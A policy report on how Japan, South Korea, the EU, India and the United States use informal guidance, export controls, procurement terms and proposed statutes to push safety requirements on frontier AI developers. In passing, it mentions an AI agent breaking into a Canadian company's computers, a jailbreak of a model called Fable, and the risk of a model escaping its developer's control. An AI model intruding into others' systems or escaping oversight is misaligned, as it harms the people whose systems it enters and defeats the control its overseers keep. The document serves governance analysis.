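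The landowner had never refused as clearly as the company in Shinagawa. Yamamoto discusses several explanations. One scholar suggests that judges give officials more freedom to settle a dispute between neighbours than to raise money for themselves. Another argues that judges can only infer from the circumstances whether someone paid freely, so a clear refusal is useful evidence but not essential.

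Yamamoto thinks the landowner should have lost, because he could have refused to pay and sued for his water. The law did allow that, but the only builder who had tried it spent months in dispute and still paid. The second explanation is therefore more persuasive. A rule that ignored the city's record would reward officials for making an example of one company, since everyone else would then pay without contesting the demand.

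Both claimants asked for compensation, which Japanese courts can award without a disposition. They could sue over the guidance's practical effect only after it had cost them money. The next step was to ask a court to quash the guidance itself.

### The hospital ruling of July 2005

In March 1997 an applicant asked the governor of Toyama, Japan, for permission to open a hospital in Takaoka. Under the Medical Care Act, a governor had to permit any hospital that met the required standards. If the area already had enough beds, he could recommend that the applicant drop the plan, but the Act set no penalty for ignoring the recommendation. The governor made this recommendation in October but granted permission in December.

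The permission came with a warning that the hospital would be refused designation as an insurance provider if it opened against the recommendation. An appeal judgment published by the Courts of Japan quotes the warning. Almost everyone in Japan has public health insurance, so a hospital without the designation would have very few patients. The threat came from a 1987 health ministry circular. In another hospital case, the Courts of Japan quote the circular's instruction to treat a hospital that had ignored a recommendation as "markedly unsuitable" for designation.

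Two courts refused to hear the applicant's challenge because the recommendation was only guidance. According to Agaroot's *病院開設中止勧告* (2018), a model answer for law students, that seemed correct because the Act treated the recommendation as a request that the applicant would follow voluntarily, so its effects appeared purely practical.

On 15 July 2005 the Supreme Court disagreed. According to Tatsumi Law Institute's *司法試験レベルもクリアできるクロスリファレンス学習【行政法】* (2024), a guide to the Japanese bar examination, the Court reasoned that anyone who ignored the recommendation would, with a considerable degree of certainty, be refused the insurance designation. Without the designation, the applicant would in practice have to give up the hospital. The Court therefore let the applicant sue to have the recommendation quashed. The applicant could also have waited and challenged the refusal of designation, but that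 would have meant building and staffing a hospital first.

That October, the Supreme Court of Japan extended the rule to a governor who had told an applicant in Tsuchiura, north-east of Tokyo, to cut a planned hospital from 308 beds to 60, and sent the case back for trial. By then the sanction had a firmer basis, because the Health Insurance Act itself allowed officials to leave surplus beds out of a designation (Kikuchi 2010, *医療計画に基づく中止勧告の行政処分性*).

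A hospital with a right to a hearing could still lose. A clinic owner in Kagoshima wanted to open a hospital with 104 beds in an area that already had 330 too many. The area had no neurosurgery department and his town had no hospital, but the governor advised him to stop. He opened it anyway, and officials refused his insurance designation in March 1998. The Supreme Court of Japan dismissed his appeal, so the sanction stood.

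The July ruling is generous by American standards, but it depends on how certain and severe the sanction is. In Toyama, officials had a written instruction to impose the sanction, and hardly any hospital could survive it. Suppose a Japanese ministry recommended a safety test for AI models and published a rule that no bank could use an untested model. A developer that sold mainly to banks could probably challenge the recommendation at once. If an official had only said that he had "tools at our disposal", as Kessler told Congress, the developer would struggle to show that any sanction was likely.

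### What the Administrative Procedure Act requires

Parliament passed the Administrative Procedure Act in November 1993, nine months after the Musashino ruling. Its main rules on guidance are:

| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 32 | Officials must stay within their agency's responsibilities, rely on voluntary cooperation and not disadvantage anyone for refusing |
| 33 | Once an applicant makes clear that it will not withdraw or change its application, officials must not obstruct its rights by continuing to press it |
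| 34 | Officials who cannot use a licensing power, or do not intend to, must not force compliance by suggesting that they could |
| 35 | Officials must explain the purpose and content of the guidance and who is responsible for it, and normally put it in writing on request |
| 36 | Officials who give the same guidance to many people must set common terms in advance and normally publish them |
| 36-2 | A person asked to correct a breach of law can ask the agency to stop if the guidance does not meet the conditions in its statute |

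Article 33 largely codifies the Shinagawa ruling. Kato Seminar pairs article 33 with article 7, which requires officials to start examining an application when it arrives. Before the Act, an office could avoid a deadline by declining to accept the application.

Under a 2014 amendment to article 35, officials who mention a licensing power while giving guidance must also cite the provision, its conditions and the reason those conditions are met. An official who asked a developer to delay a model and added "you saw what happened to Fable" would have to name the export rule and explain why it applied to the new model. If the official did not intend to use the rule, article 34 would forbid the remark.

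These protections have gaps. Article 36-2 covers only guidance that a statute provides for, so it does not protect against a purely informal request. The Act's rules on guidance also do not apply to local governments, which gave the guidance in both Shinagawa and Musashino, although many local governments have adopted similar rules.

### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's main AI law, the AI Promotion Act, relies heavily on guidance. Parliament passed it in May 2025, and all of it was in force by September. The Act creates no licence for AI models and sets no fines. Article 7 requires companies that develop or use AI to cooperate with government policy, but sets no penalty for refusing. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms, which it did that December.

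Under article 16, the government is to study cases in which improper development or use of AI has harmed people's rights. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information or take "other necessary measures". Those measures could include naming a company in public, but probably not a fine or a ban, because the Act mentions neither. Guidance under article 16 has a statutory basis, but the Administrative Procedure Act still makes compliance voluntary.

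An early occasion for such guidance came in January 2026, when X users were making sexualised images of real people with its chatbot, Grok. The Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards, and Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for AI, said the government would consider every option if it did not. X restricted the feature that week. But Britain, California and several other governments were also pressing X, and some of them could impose penalties, so the Japanese request may have made little difference.

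X would have found it hard to challenge that request under the hospital ruling. No rule linked a refusal to the loss of anything X needed to operate in Japan, and a warning that the government will consider its options is not a near-certain sanction. Without such a sanction, the request is also easy to ignore. A Japanese ministry that wanted more leverage would have to attach a real sanction to its guidance, and the more certain the sanction, the more likely a court would be to review the guidance.

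### South Korea's test of regulatory character

South Koreans can complain directly to the Constitutional Court when an "exercise of public power" violates their basic rights. Ordinary administrative guidance does not count, because people are free to ignore it. South Korea's Administrative Procedures Act forbids officials from forcing people to follow guidance or punishing them for refusing.

South Korea's Constitutional Court first dealt with disguised pressure in a case about Kukje, once the country's seventh-largest business group. In February 1985 the finance minister, with President Chun Doo-hwan's approval, decided to break up the group. He had Kukje's main bank announce the plan and sell off the companies, as though the bank had made a commercial decision about a troubled borrower. Kukje's chairman, Yang Chung-mo, could not bring a constitutional complaint then because the Court did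 not exist until 1988.

In July 1993 the Court ruled that the minister had exercised public power, because the bank had carried out his decision rather than its own, and that he had violated the constitution. The judges held that the government needs a statute to take control of a private company, even in an emergency, and that the minister had infringed the freedom to run a business and the right to equal treatment. The ruling came eight years after the minister acted and did not return the group to Yang.

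In 2003 the Court set a general test, under which guidance becomes an exercise of public power when it goes beyond a request for cooperation and has a strongly regulatory or binding character. The education minister had told state universities to change rules that gave their professors' councils the power to make decisions. The Court accepted that this was administrative guidance in form, but held that it met the test because the universities could expect to suffer if they refused.

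The test divided the judges in a case about cryptocurrency. In December 2017, as prices soared, the Financial Services Commission asked banks to stop providing new virtual accounts, the numbered accounts through which customers sent money to cryptocurrency exchanges. The next month it allowed deposits only between accounts in the customer's real name. No statute required either measure. A lawyer complained that the commission had restricted his property rights and his freedom to trade.

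In November 2021 the Court dismissed his complaint by five votes to four without deciding whether the measures were constitutional. The majority thought the banks had cooperated voluntarily, because they already had duties to prevent money laundering and their own reasons to be wary of anonymous traders, and the commission had not set a penalty for refusing. The four dissenters replied that no bank could realistically have refused, because the commission supervised the banks and could punish them on other grounds. They would have struck down the measures because restrictions of such importance to the public needed a statute.

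The dissenters described the banks' position more realistically. A regulator that inspects a bank every year can get it to comply without naming a penalty, as the American guidance on leveraged loans showed. But the majority's point about causation was reasonable, because a bank worried about money laundering might have closed the accounts without being asked. By the time of the ruling, South Korea's legislature had written the real-name rule into its money-laundering law.

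In March 2023 the Court was more willing to treat guidance as an exercise of public power. The same commission had told banks in December 2019 to stop giving mortgages on homes worth more than 1.5 billion won, then about $1.3 million. This was also guidance in form, but the judges held that they could review it because it prohibited a type of loan and officials had planned inspections to check that banks complied. They then upheld it by five votes to four.

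The clearest difference between the two cases is the planned inspections, which showed that officials meant to enforce the request. The cases are hard to distinguish by how much pressure the banks felt. If the South Korean government asked developers to delay a powerful model and sent inspectors to check whether they had, the request would probably be reviewable. A telephone call alone might have the same effect on the developers without being reviewable.

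### The European Union's requirement of binding effects

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets EU judges annul acts of the EU's institutions. The article excludes "recommendations and opinions", and for the EU's agencies it covers only acts intended to have legal effects on others. A challenger generally has two months to sue. A company must also usually show that the act concerns it directly, and often individually.

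*Belgium v Commission* (2018) tested the exclusion. In 2014 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a recommendation on protecting people who gamble online. Among other things, it asked member states to make operators check players' identities and keep children out. Belgium argued that the Commission had no power to harmonise gambling law and was doing so indirectly. Michal Bobek, the Advocate General who advised the Court of Justice on the case, thought judges should be able to review a recommendation whose wording and context would lead people to treat it as binding.

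The Court dismissed Belgium's case. It was willing to look past a document's title to see whether a supposed recommendation was really an order, but this one used mostly non-mandatory language and stated that member states kept their right to regulate gambling. Belgium argued that the recommendation had a legal effect because national courts must take recommendations into account when they interpret the law. The judges replied that if this were enough, every recommendation would be open to challenge, which the treaty plainly rules out.

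French banks got further in *FBF v ACPR* (2021) by starting in a national court. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, had issued guidelines on how banks should design and sell products such as mortgages. National supervisors had to "make every effort" to comply with them or explain why they would not. In 2017 the French supervisor, the ACPR, announced that it would comply and that it expected banks to do the same. The French Banking Federation challenged that announcement in France's highest administrative court.

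Under French law, the French judges could hear the case because of the announcement's practical effect. Since 2016 their court has reviewed non-binding statements by regulators if they have notable effects, especially economic ones, or aim to change people's behaviour significantly. The judges asked the Court of Justice whether the guidelines behind the announcement were valid.

The Court of Justice held that nobody could have the guidelines annulled under article 263, because they did not bind supervisors or banks. But a national court could still ask it to rule on their validity, even in a case brought by someone who could not have sued in the EU courts. The Court required strict review of whether the agency had kept within its powers, because an agency could otherwise extend its powers by issuing guidelines. It found that these guidelines were within the agency's powers, so the banks lost.

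This route depends on national procedure. If a country's courts refuse to hear challenges to a supervisor's announcement, a bank there might have to disobey the guidelines and wait for a penalty before a judge could ask the question.

### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU also uses voluntary guidance for frontier models, but the guidance rests on a statute. The AI Act of 2024 requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them and adopt a copyright policy. Companies with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine companies that breach them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

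Independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act, while other companies must show compliance in another adequate way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

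The Commission published separate guidelines that month on which companies and models the Act covers. In them it also warned that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. That extra scrutiny is a practical sanction for not signing. But Meta, which did not sign, has the same duties under the Act as the companies that did, whereas a company that declines the American review has no statutory safety duty to meet in another way.

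If Meta asked the EU courts to annul the code, it would probably fail for the same reason as Belgium. The code binds nobody who has not signed it, and the Act expressly allows other means of compliance. The French banks' route would be difficult too, because the Act gives the Commission, not national regulators, the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so Meta would have no announcement by a French or Irish supervisor to challenge. A national court might still have to consider a question about the code in a private lawsuit, for instance if a publisher cited its copyright chapter against a developer.

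A developer could get a full hearing once the Commission fined it, since the Act lets the Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The developer could also challenge the guidelines at that point. For example, the Commission suggests in them that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Act contains no such figure, so a company fined on that basis could argue that the Commission had misread the Act. The Commission accepts in the guidelines that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

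The code's status could also change, because the Act lets the Commission formally approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. That decision would be a legal act, so a developer that objected to the code would have a much better argument that the courts could review it.

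## Whether these methods could carry safety requirements for frontier developers

The United States, Britain and Japan have no statute like the EU's AI Act, so officials there who want frontier developers to take safety measures have to use powers that legislatures gave them for other purposes. Those powers suit some measures much better than others.

### Three requirements and four levers

Suppose a government publishes guidance asking every frontier developer to do three things:

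- give an independent tester 30 days with each new model before release, and publish a summary of the results
- keep model weights under a published security standard that limits who can copy them and requires mock break-ins by outsiders
- tell the government within 72 hours of discovering that a model has broken the limits its operator set

Of the requirements, the security standard is the best suited to enforcement through export licences, because a spy who copies a model's weights can send them abroad just as a company can by exporting them. The Commerce Department could therefore announce that it will license foreign employees' access to weights only at companies that meet the standard. Testing is less closely related to exports, because many of the faults a test might find would endanger Americans using the model at home. Some incidents involve other countries, such as an AI agent breaking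 into a Canadian company's computers, but many do not.

A purchasing term could include all three requirements if it applied only to the model an agency was buying. Pentagon contractors already have to report many cyberattacks on their systems within 72 hours, and an agency has an obvious interest in learning quickly if its own coding assistant misbehaves. A term that also covered models the government does not use would raise legal problems.

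Exclusion also suits the security standard, because Congress wrote the supply chain statutes to address threats like a hostile intelligence service that could secretly alter a model. It suits testing and reporting requirements less well, because a developer that declines a test or reports an incident on the fifth day has not sabotaged anything.

A public promise works best for the 72-hour report, because a company either meets the deadline or misses it. But consumer protection agencies can only enforce promises that companies choose to make.

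No court in the three countries has ruled on such a package, so the entries below are inferences from the cases and statutes.

| Lever | Country | Likely force | Likely route to court | Weakest legal point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | United States | Very strong: export controls can stop sales overnight | A claim that officials exceeded their powers or broke the Constitution | Remote use may not be an export, and skipping a test is not an export risk |
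| Licence | United Kingdom | Weak: officials would have to use an unrelated permission, such as planning | Judicial review of the refusal | Improper purpose |
| Licence | Japan | Moderate: export permission on security grounds | A suit to quash the refusal | Officials may not use a licensing power to force compliance with guidance |
| Purchasing term | United States | Small directly, larger through contractors | A bid protest or a suit against the policy | The link to efficient purchasing, if the term covers other models |
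| Purchasing term | United Kingdom | Small | A claim under the Procurement Act | Criteria must relate to what the department is buying |
| Purchasing term | Japan | Small | Probably a claim for compensation | Officials may not disadvantage a company for refusing guidance |
| Exclusion | United States | Strong, because contractors may drop the product too | The D.C. Circuit or a district court, depending on the statute | Declining a test is neither sabotage nor manipulation |
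| Exclusion | United Kingdom | Moderate | A claim under the Procurement Act | Officials must identify a real security threat |
| Exclusion | Japan | Moderate | Probably compensation, or a suit to quash the guidance if ruin is nearly certain | The same ban on penalising refusal |
| Enforceable promise | United States | Weak at first, stronger once an FTC order exists | The developer's defence when the FTC sues | The promise may be vague or unimportant to customers |
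| Enforceable promise | United Kingdom | Moderate: a regulator can impose fines | An appeal against the fine | The law protects consumers, not business customers |
| Enforceable promise | Japan | Weak: an order to stop misleading claims | A suit to quash the order | The claim must concern what the company sells |

Britain's advantage in enforcing companies' promises comes from a 2024 statute. It lets the Competition and Markets Authority fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first.

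Testing before release has the weakest legal support of the three requirements. A government can insist on it for models it buys. To require it for a model sold only to the public, officials would have to use a licence or an exclusion for a reason that a court might well reject.

### What the levers are worth to a developer

The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year if spread evenly. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.555 billion, or about $46 billion at an annual rate (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), so the yearly ceiling was about 0.2 per cent of revenue. It was about 3 per cent when the Pentagon awarded the agreement, because Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter was $787 million.

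These shares are rough estimates. Anthropic left its run-rate figure blank in the filing, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, and multiplying one quarter's revenue by four gives a poor forecast for a company growing this fast. The $200 million was the maximum payment, and it omits sales to other agencies and through contractors. seldondance's *The Thirty-Minute Proof*, a newsletter essay, puts the share at just under 1.5 per cent, but it uses an earlier run rate of $14 billion and counts the whole two-year ceiling against a single year.

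On any of these figures, Anthropic could lose the agreement without much financial harm. Yet it estimated that the government's measures of February 2026 would cost it several billion dollars that year. A loss of even $2 billion would be twenty times the agreement's annual value, and much of it would presumably have come from private customers.

Contractors and cloud companies account for the difference. Amazon and Google resell Anthropic's models and also supply the government, so a term in their federal contracts could affect many of Anthropic's customers at once. If contractors that provided 5 per cent of Anthropic's revenue switched to a competitor, it would lose about $2.3 billion a year. But the two cloud companies have reasons to resist, because both own stakes in Anthropic and, Rijo reports, Anthropic owes them and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing power.

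An order that stops sales can, within weeks, cost a developer more than a lost contract. Anthropic took in about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If the two models in the June export order had brought in a tenth of that, 18 days without them would have cost about $230 million. The loss would have been smaller to the extent that customers used its older models instead, as some would have.

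The timing of a delay also makes it expensive. Dean Ball, who contributed to the administration's AI strategy and was about to join OpenAI, explains in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that developers recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink.

### Who escapes

These methods work badly against a company that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. Officials can press the company before release, but nobody can recall the copies afterwards. A standard for guarding the weights would then be pointless, and the developer might never hear about incidents on other people's computers. American export rules also generally exclude published software.

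Foreign developers are largely out of reach too. CEPA, a research centre on transatlantic policy, points out that American export controls don't apply to Chinese models, many of which have fewer safeguards than Fable and could match it within months. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) warns that each sudden American shutdown pushes customers towards cheaper Chinese products. The US government can keep those products out of federal systems, but it can't make their developers accept testing.

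This is a good reason to coordinate with other governments but a weaker one for doing nothing at home. If the most dangerous abilities appear first at a few American companies, testing at those companies gives everyone else time to prepare. This benefit shrinks as competitors catch up.

A developer that sells only to consumers, not to the government or its contractors, could ignore purchasing terms and exclusion, but it would still have to worry about export controls and its own advertising.

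Models that a company never releases are easier to overlook. Ball expects developers to use a large share of their computing power to run models internally that help build better ones. A test before release would not cover those models, but the security standard and the 72-hour report would.

### India's advisory of March 2024

India tried to impose something close to a testing requirement without settled legal authority. On 1 March 2024 its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling internet platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indians an "under-tested" or unreliable AI model. It also told them to label such models with a warning that they could be wrong, and to report within 15 days on what they had done. The week before, ministers had objected to an answer that Google's Gemini gave about the prime minister, Narendra Modi.

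The ministry cited the Information Technology Act 2000 and rules made under it in 2021, which protect platforms from liability for what their users post if the platforms take proper care. Neither the Act nor the rules expressly created a licence for AI models. The practical sanction was the risk of losing the liability protection, which is a serious risk for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

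The advisory didn't explain how much testing was enough or how long officials would take to decide. After start-ups complained, a junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, posted on 4 March that the permission requirement applied to large platforms and not to start-ups, though the advisory contained no such exemption. On 15 March the ministry issued a new advisory that dropped the permission requirement and the 15-day report but kept the labelling requirement.

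Public criticism ended the requirement before any court ruled on it. It lasted two weeks, which was too short to show whether companies would have held back their models. The ministry kept the part easiest to connect with platforms' existing duties and dropped the part that looked most like a new licence. Officials elsewhere who want testing before release would have the same difficulty, and would at least need to define the test and say which companies it covered.

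### The case for guidance

India's ministry could correct its mistake in a fortnight because it had not passed a law. That flexibility is valuable when standards are immature. Ball warned in June that a safety standard written then might be irrelevant by September. He also thinks nobody can work out good safeguards without watching how people use a released model, which favours rules that officials can revise.

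Guidance can also prepare the way for legislation. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu 2026) describes two precedents. One is the voluntary Cybersecurity Framework that NIST published in 2014 for companies that run critical infrastructure. Two years later, officials rewrote the annual security audits of federal agencies to match it. In 2017 President Trump ordered agencies to use it, and the White House budget office gave them 90 days to report on their risks. An agency that did badly could have trouble getting money for its computers. Contractors followed, and states including Ohio and Utah gave companies with such security programmes a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches.

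President Obama's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights of 2012 also began as voluntary principles. His administration drafted a bill in 2015 to make them enforceable, but businesses thought it too strict, privacy groups thought it too weak, and nobody in Congress sponsored it. Liu attributes the different outcomes to leverage. The government controlled its agencies' budgets and its suppliers' contracts, but it was not Facebook's customer in any comparable way.

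Her comparison supports a narrower conclusion than her title suggests. The cybersecurity framework is still generally voluntary for private infrastructure companies, so even this successful example became binding mainly on agencies and their suppliers. AI developers do want federal business, as she argues, but the same approach would lead to tests of only the frontier models that agencies buy.

Companies have their own reasons to prefer a voluntary scheme. Tillipman notes that by accepting the executive order, developers could help write terms that did not yet exist and strengthen their argument against a mandatory law. These incentives make early cooperation easy to get, but they may also weaken the terms.

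### Secrecy and favouritism

Critics from across the political spectrum call the present American arrangement de facto licensing, and many of them object to its secrecy more than to oversight itself. Ball wrote in June that nobody, including the officials who gave approval, knew what a company had to do to get it. Londoño, writing for the Cato Institute, opposes a licensing agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration but thinks the informal version may be worse. An agency set up by Congress would have to publish its reasons, hear appeals and stay within its statute.

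Officials can answer that developers would train their models to pass a public test. Tillipman accepts that this justifies keeping the test questions and attack methods secret, but it does not justify hiding the reasons for restricting a particular model. It also does not explain why officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments a week after the executive order, as Tillipman reports, citing the Wall Street Journal.

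Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner warns that officials could secretly let the Republican National Committee use a powerful new model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats, though he has no evidence that anyone has done this. The R Street Institute, which favours limited government, objects that officials restricted Anthropic over a jailbreak that reportedly also worked on a competitor's model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but complains that nobody could tell whether officials had acted for safety or to hurt a company they disliked.

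The government's best evidence against favouritism is that two weeks later it asked OpenAI, which was on better terms with the administration, to limit GPT-5.6. Even Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Legislation would not remove the danger of favouritism. Londoño believes that the Food and Drug Administration has also delayed products for political reasons. But legislation could require officials to create a record that a court could compare with their treatment of other companies.

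### Fragility and entrenchment

An administration can drop informal requirements as quickly as it imposes them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such volatility undercuts safety and governance worldwide. Contracts can be unstable too. Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement of February 2026. After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive announced new limits on domestic surveillance within days, in a social media post. Tillipman adds that contracts bind only those who sign them and that a contractor's remedy usually arrives long after the disputed use.

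But she expects the frontier review to outlast this administration, as FedRAMP outlasted the one that created it. These views are compatible, because FedRAMP survived through many agencies relying on it and writing it into their contracts, whereas the June export order was a letter to one company. The R Street Institute fears that any later president could use export controls in the same way against another developer. A safety requirement could therefore lapse when the officials who wanted it leave, while their successors keep the power used to enforce it.

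Large developers may gain from a demanding review, because they can afford to send engineers to Washington and a start-up with one product often cannot. Londoño lists capture by industry among the likely results of any vetting system. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* suggests that Anthropic might regard the June shutdown as a partial win, because it created a precedent for the licensing the company wanted. There is little evidence for this. Anthropic lost sales and publicly disputed the order, although it supports giving the government power to block dangerous models.

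A size threshold would protect most start-ups. The framework that Anthropic published in June would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A company just above the threshold would still face the same review as Google.

In reply to the worry about capture, Rasser points out that the June shutdown began with a private complaint from Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. He thinks an agency with fixed rules would be harder for companies to influence than the present system. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that the present system is easy to improve on.

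### How to make the guidance more defensible

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* goes further than the published threshold De Mooy suggested. It asks officials to publish which abilities trigger a review, how serious a fault must be, how much notice the company gets, and how it can appeal. Tillipman proposes that CAISI publish a common method and accredit several outside testers, and that the NSA supply secret threat information in a confidential annex. Using several testers would also prevent any single institution from having access to every unreleased model.

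Written reasons would help most when officials restrict a model that people already use. The Atlantic Council proposes that officials first make a written finding of broad, continuing harm and send it to the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours. The restriction would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. Under this proposal, Anthropic would have had a written finding to dispute in June 2026, though Fable might not have stayed on sale.

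Rasser adds a 72-hour emergency review. This is much shorter than the months developers spend testing their own models because reviewers would only check one reported fault against what they already knew from the ordinary pre-release test. They could then match the remedy to the fault. A narrow jailbreak might need only a patch and monitoring, while a dangerous ability with weak safeguards might justify limiting the model to selected customers. Officials would have to issue a full written decision within 30 days, or the order would lapse.

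Agencies could create an internal appeal without new legislation, but they could not restore the judicial review that export law mostly removes. This is one reason Conner wants Congress to guarantee access to a judge whichever power officials use.

The requirement must also be related to the sanction that enforces it. If officials used an export licence or a contract to punish a company for skipping an unrelated test, publishing the procedure would not fix the problem. The Atlantic Council suggests that the Commerce Department should restrict a model only after CAISI makes a written finding about it. It also warns that developers may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can trigger a restriction, so it suggests that the threshold for review should not depend on what companies volunteer.

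Some of these improvements would make the guidance easier to challenge in an American court, because criteria that officials always follow look like a binding rule. An agency could prepare for this by taking public comments before issuing the guidance, but that would add months, and speed is part of the reason for using guidance.

CAISI would also need more people. It has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, according to Rasser, who cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year. If several companies finished models in the same month, an agency that small could easily have to make some of them wait for their 30-day test.

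### Proposed statutes

Rozenshtein thought the June order had a plausible legal basis but still wanted Congress to set standards and a procedure for restricting frontier models. Several bills would do so, and they differ most in who could stop a model.

Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in the summer of 2026, would give that power to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would also require independent audits, continuing safety assessments and incident reports, so it would cover much of the package above. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead let the Secretary of Homeland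 Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain kinds of catastrophe.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which only a federal judge in Washington could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

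The judge would provide the independent check that Anthropic lacked in June. The high threshold would benefit the company, and the Commerce Department would have struggled to meet it on the public evidence about the Fable jailbreak. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Ball prefers to have government-certified private auditors check whether developers follow their own safety plans. He would regulate the company instead of each model, because models change quickly and much of the risk may arise before release. A certified developer could receive some protection from lawsuits or preference in federal purchasing. Agencies could offer the purchasing preference now, within procurement law, but federal protection from lawsuits would need a statute. Ball concedes that a company could pass an audit of a bad plan, but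 he argues that developers are currently best placed to write good plans and that auditors would improve those plans with experience.

Federal proposals to override state AI laws are another obstacle. A draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would override them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Anthropic's draft would override some of them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override some state laws and would impose a duty of care on AI companies. A weak federal law that overrode state laws could leave developers with fewer binding duties than they have now.

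Democrats won majorities in Congress in November 2026, but a Republican president can veto their bills. Crowell & Moring's lawyers see bipartisan support for binding rules on frontier models but think the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.
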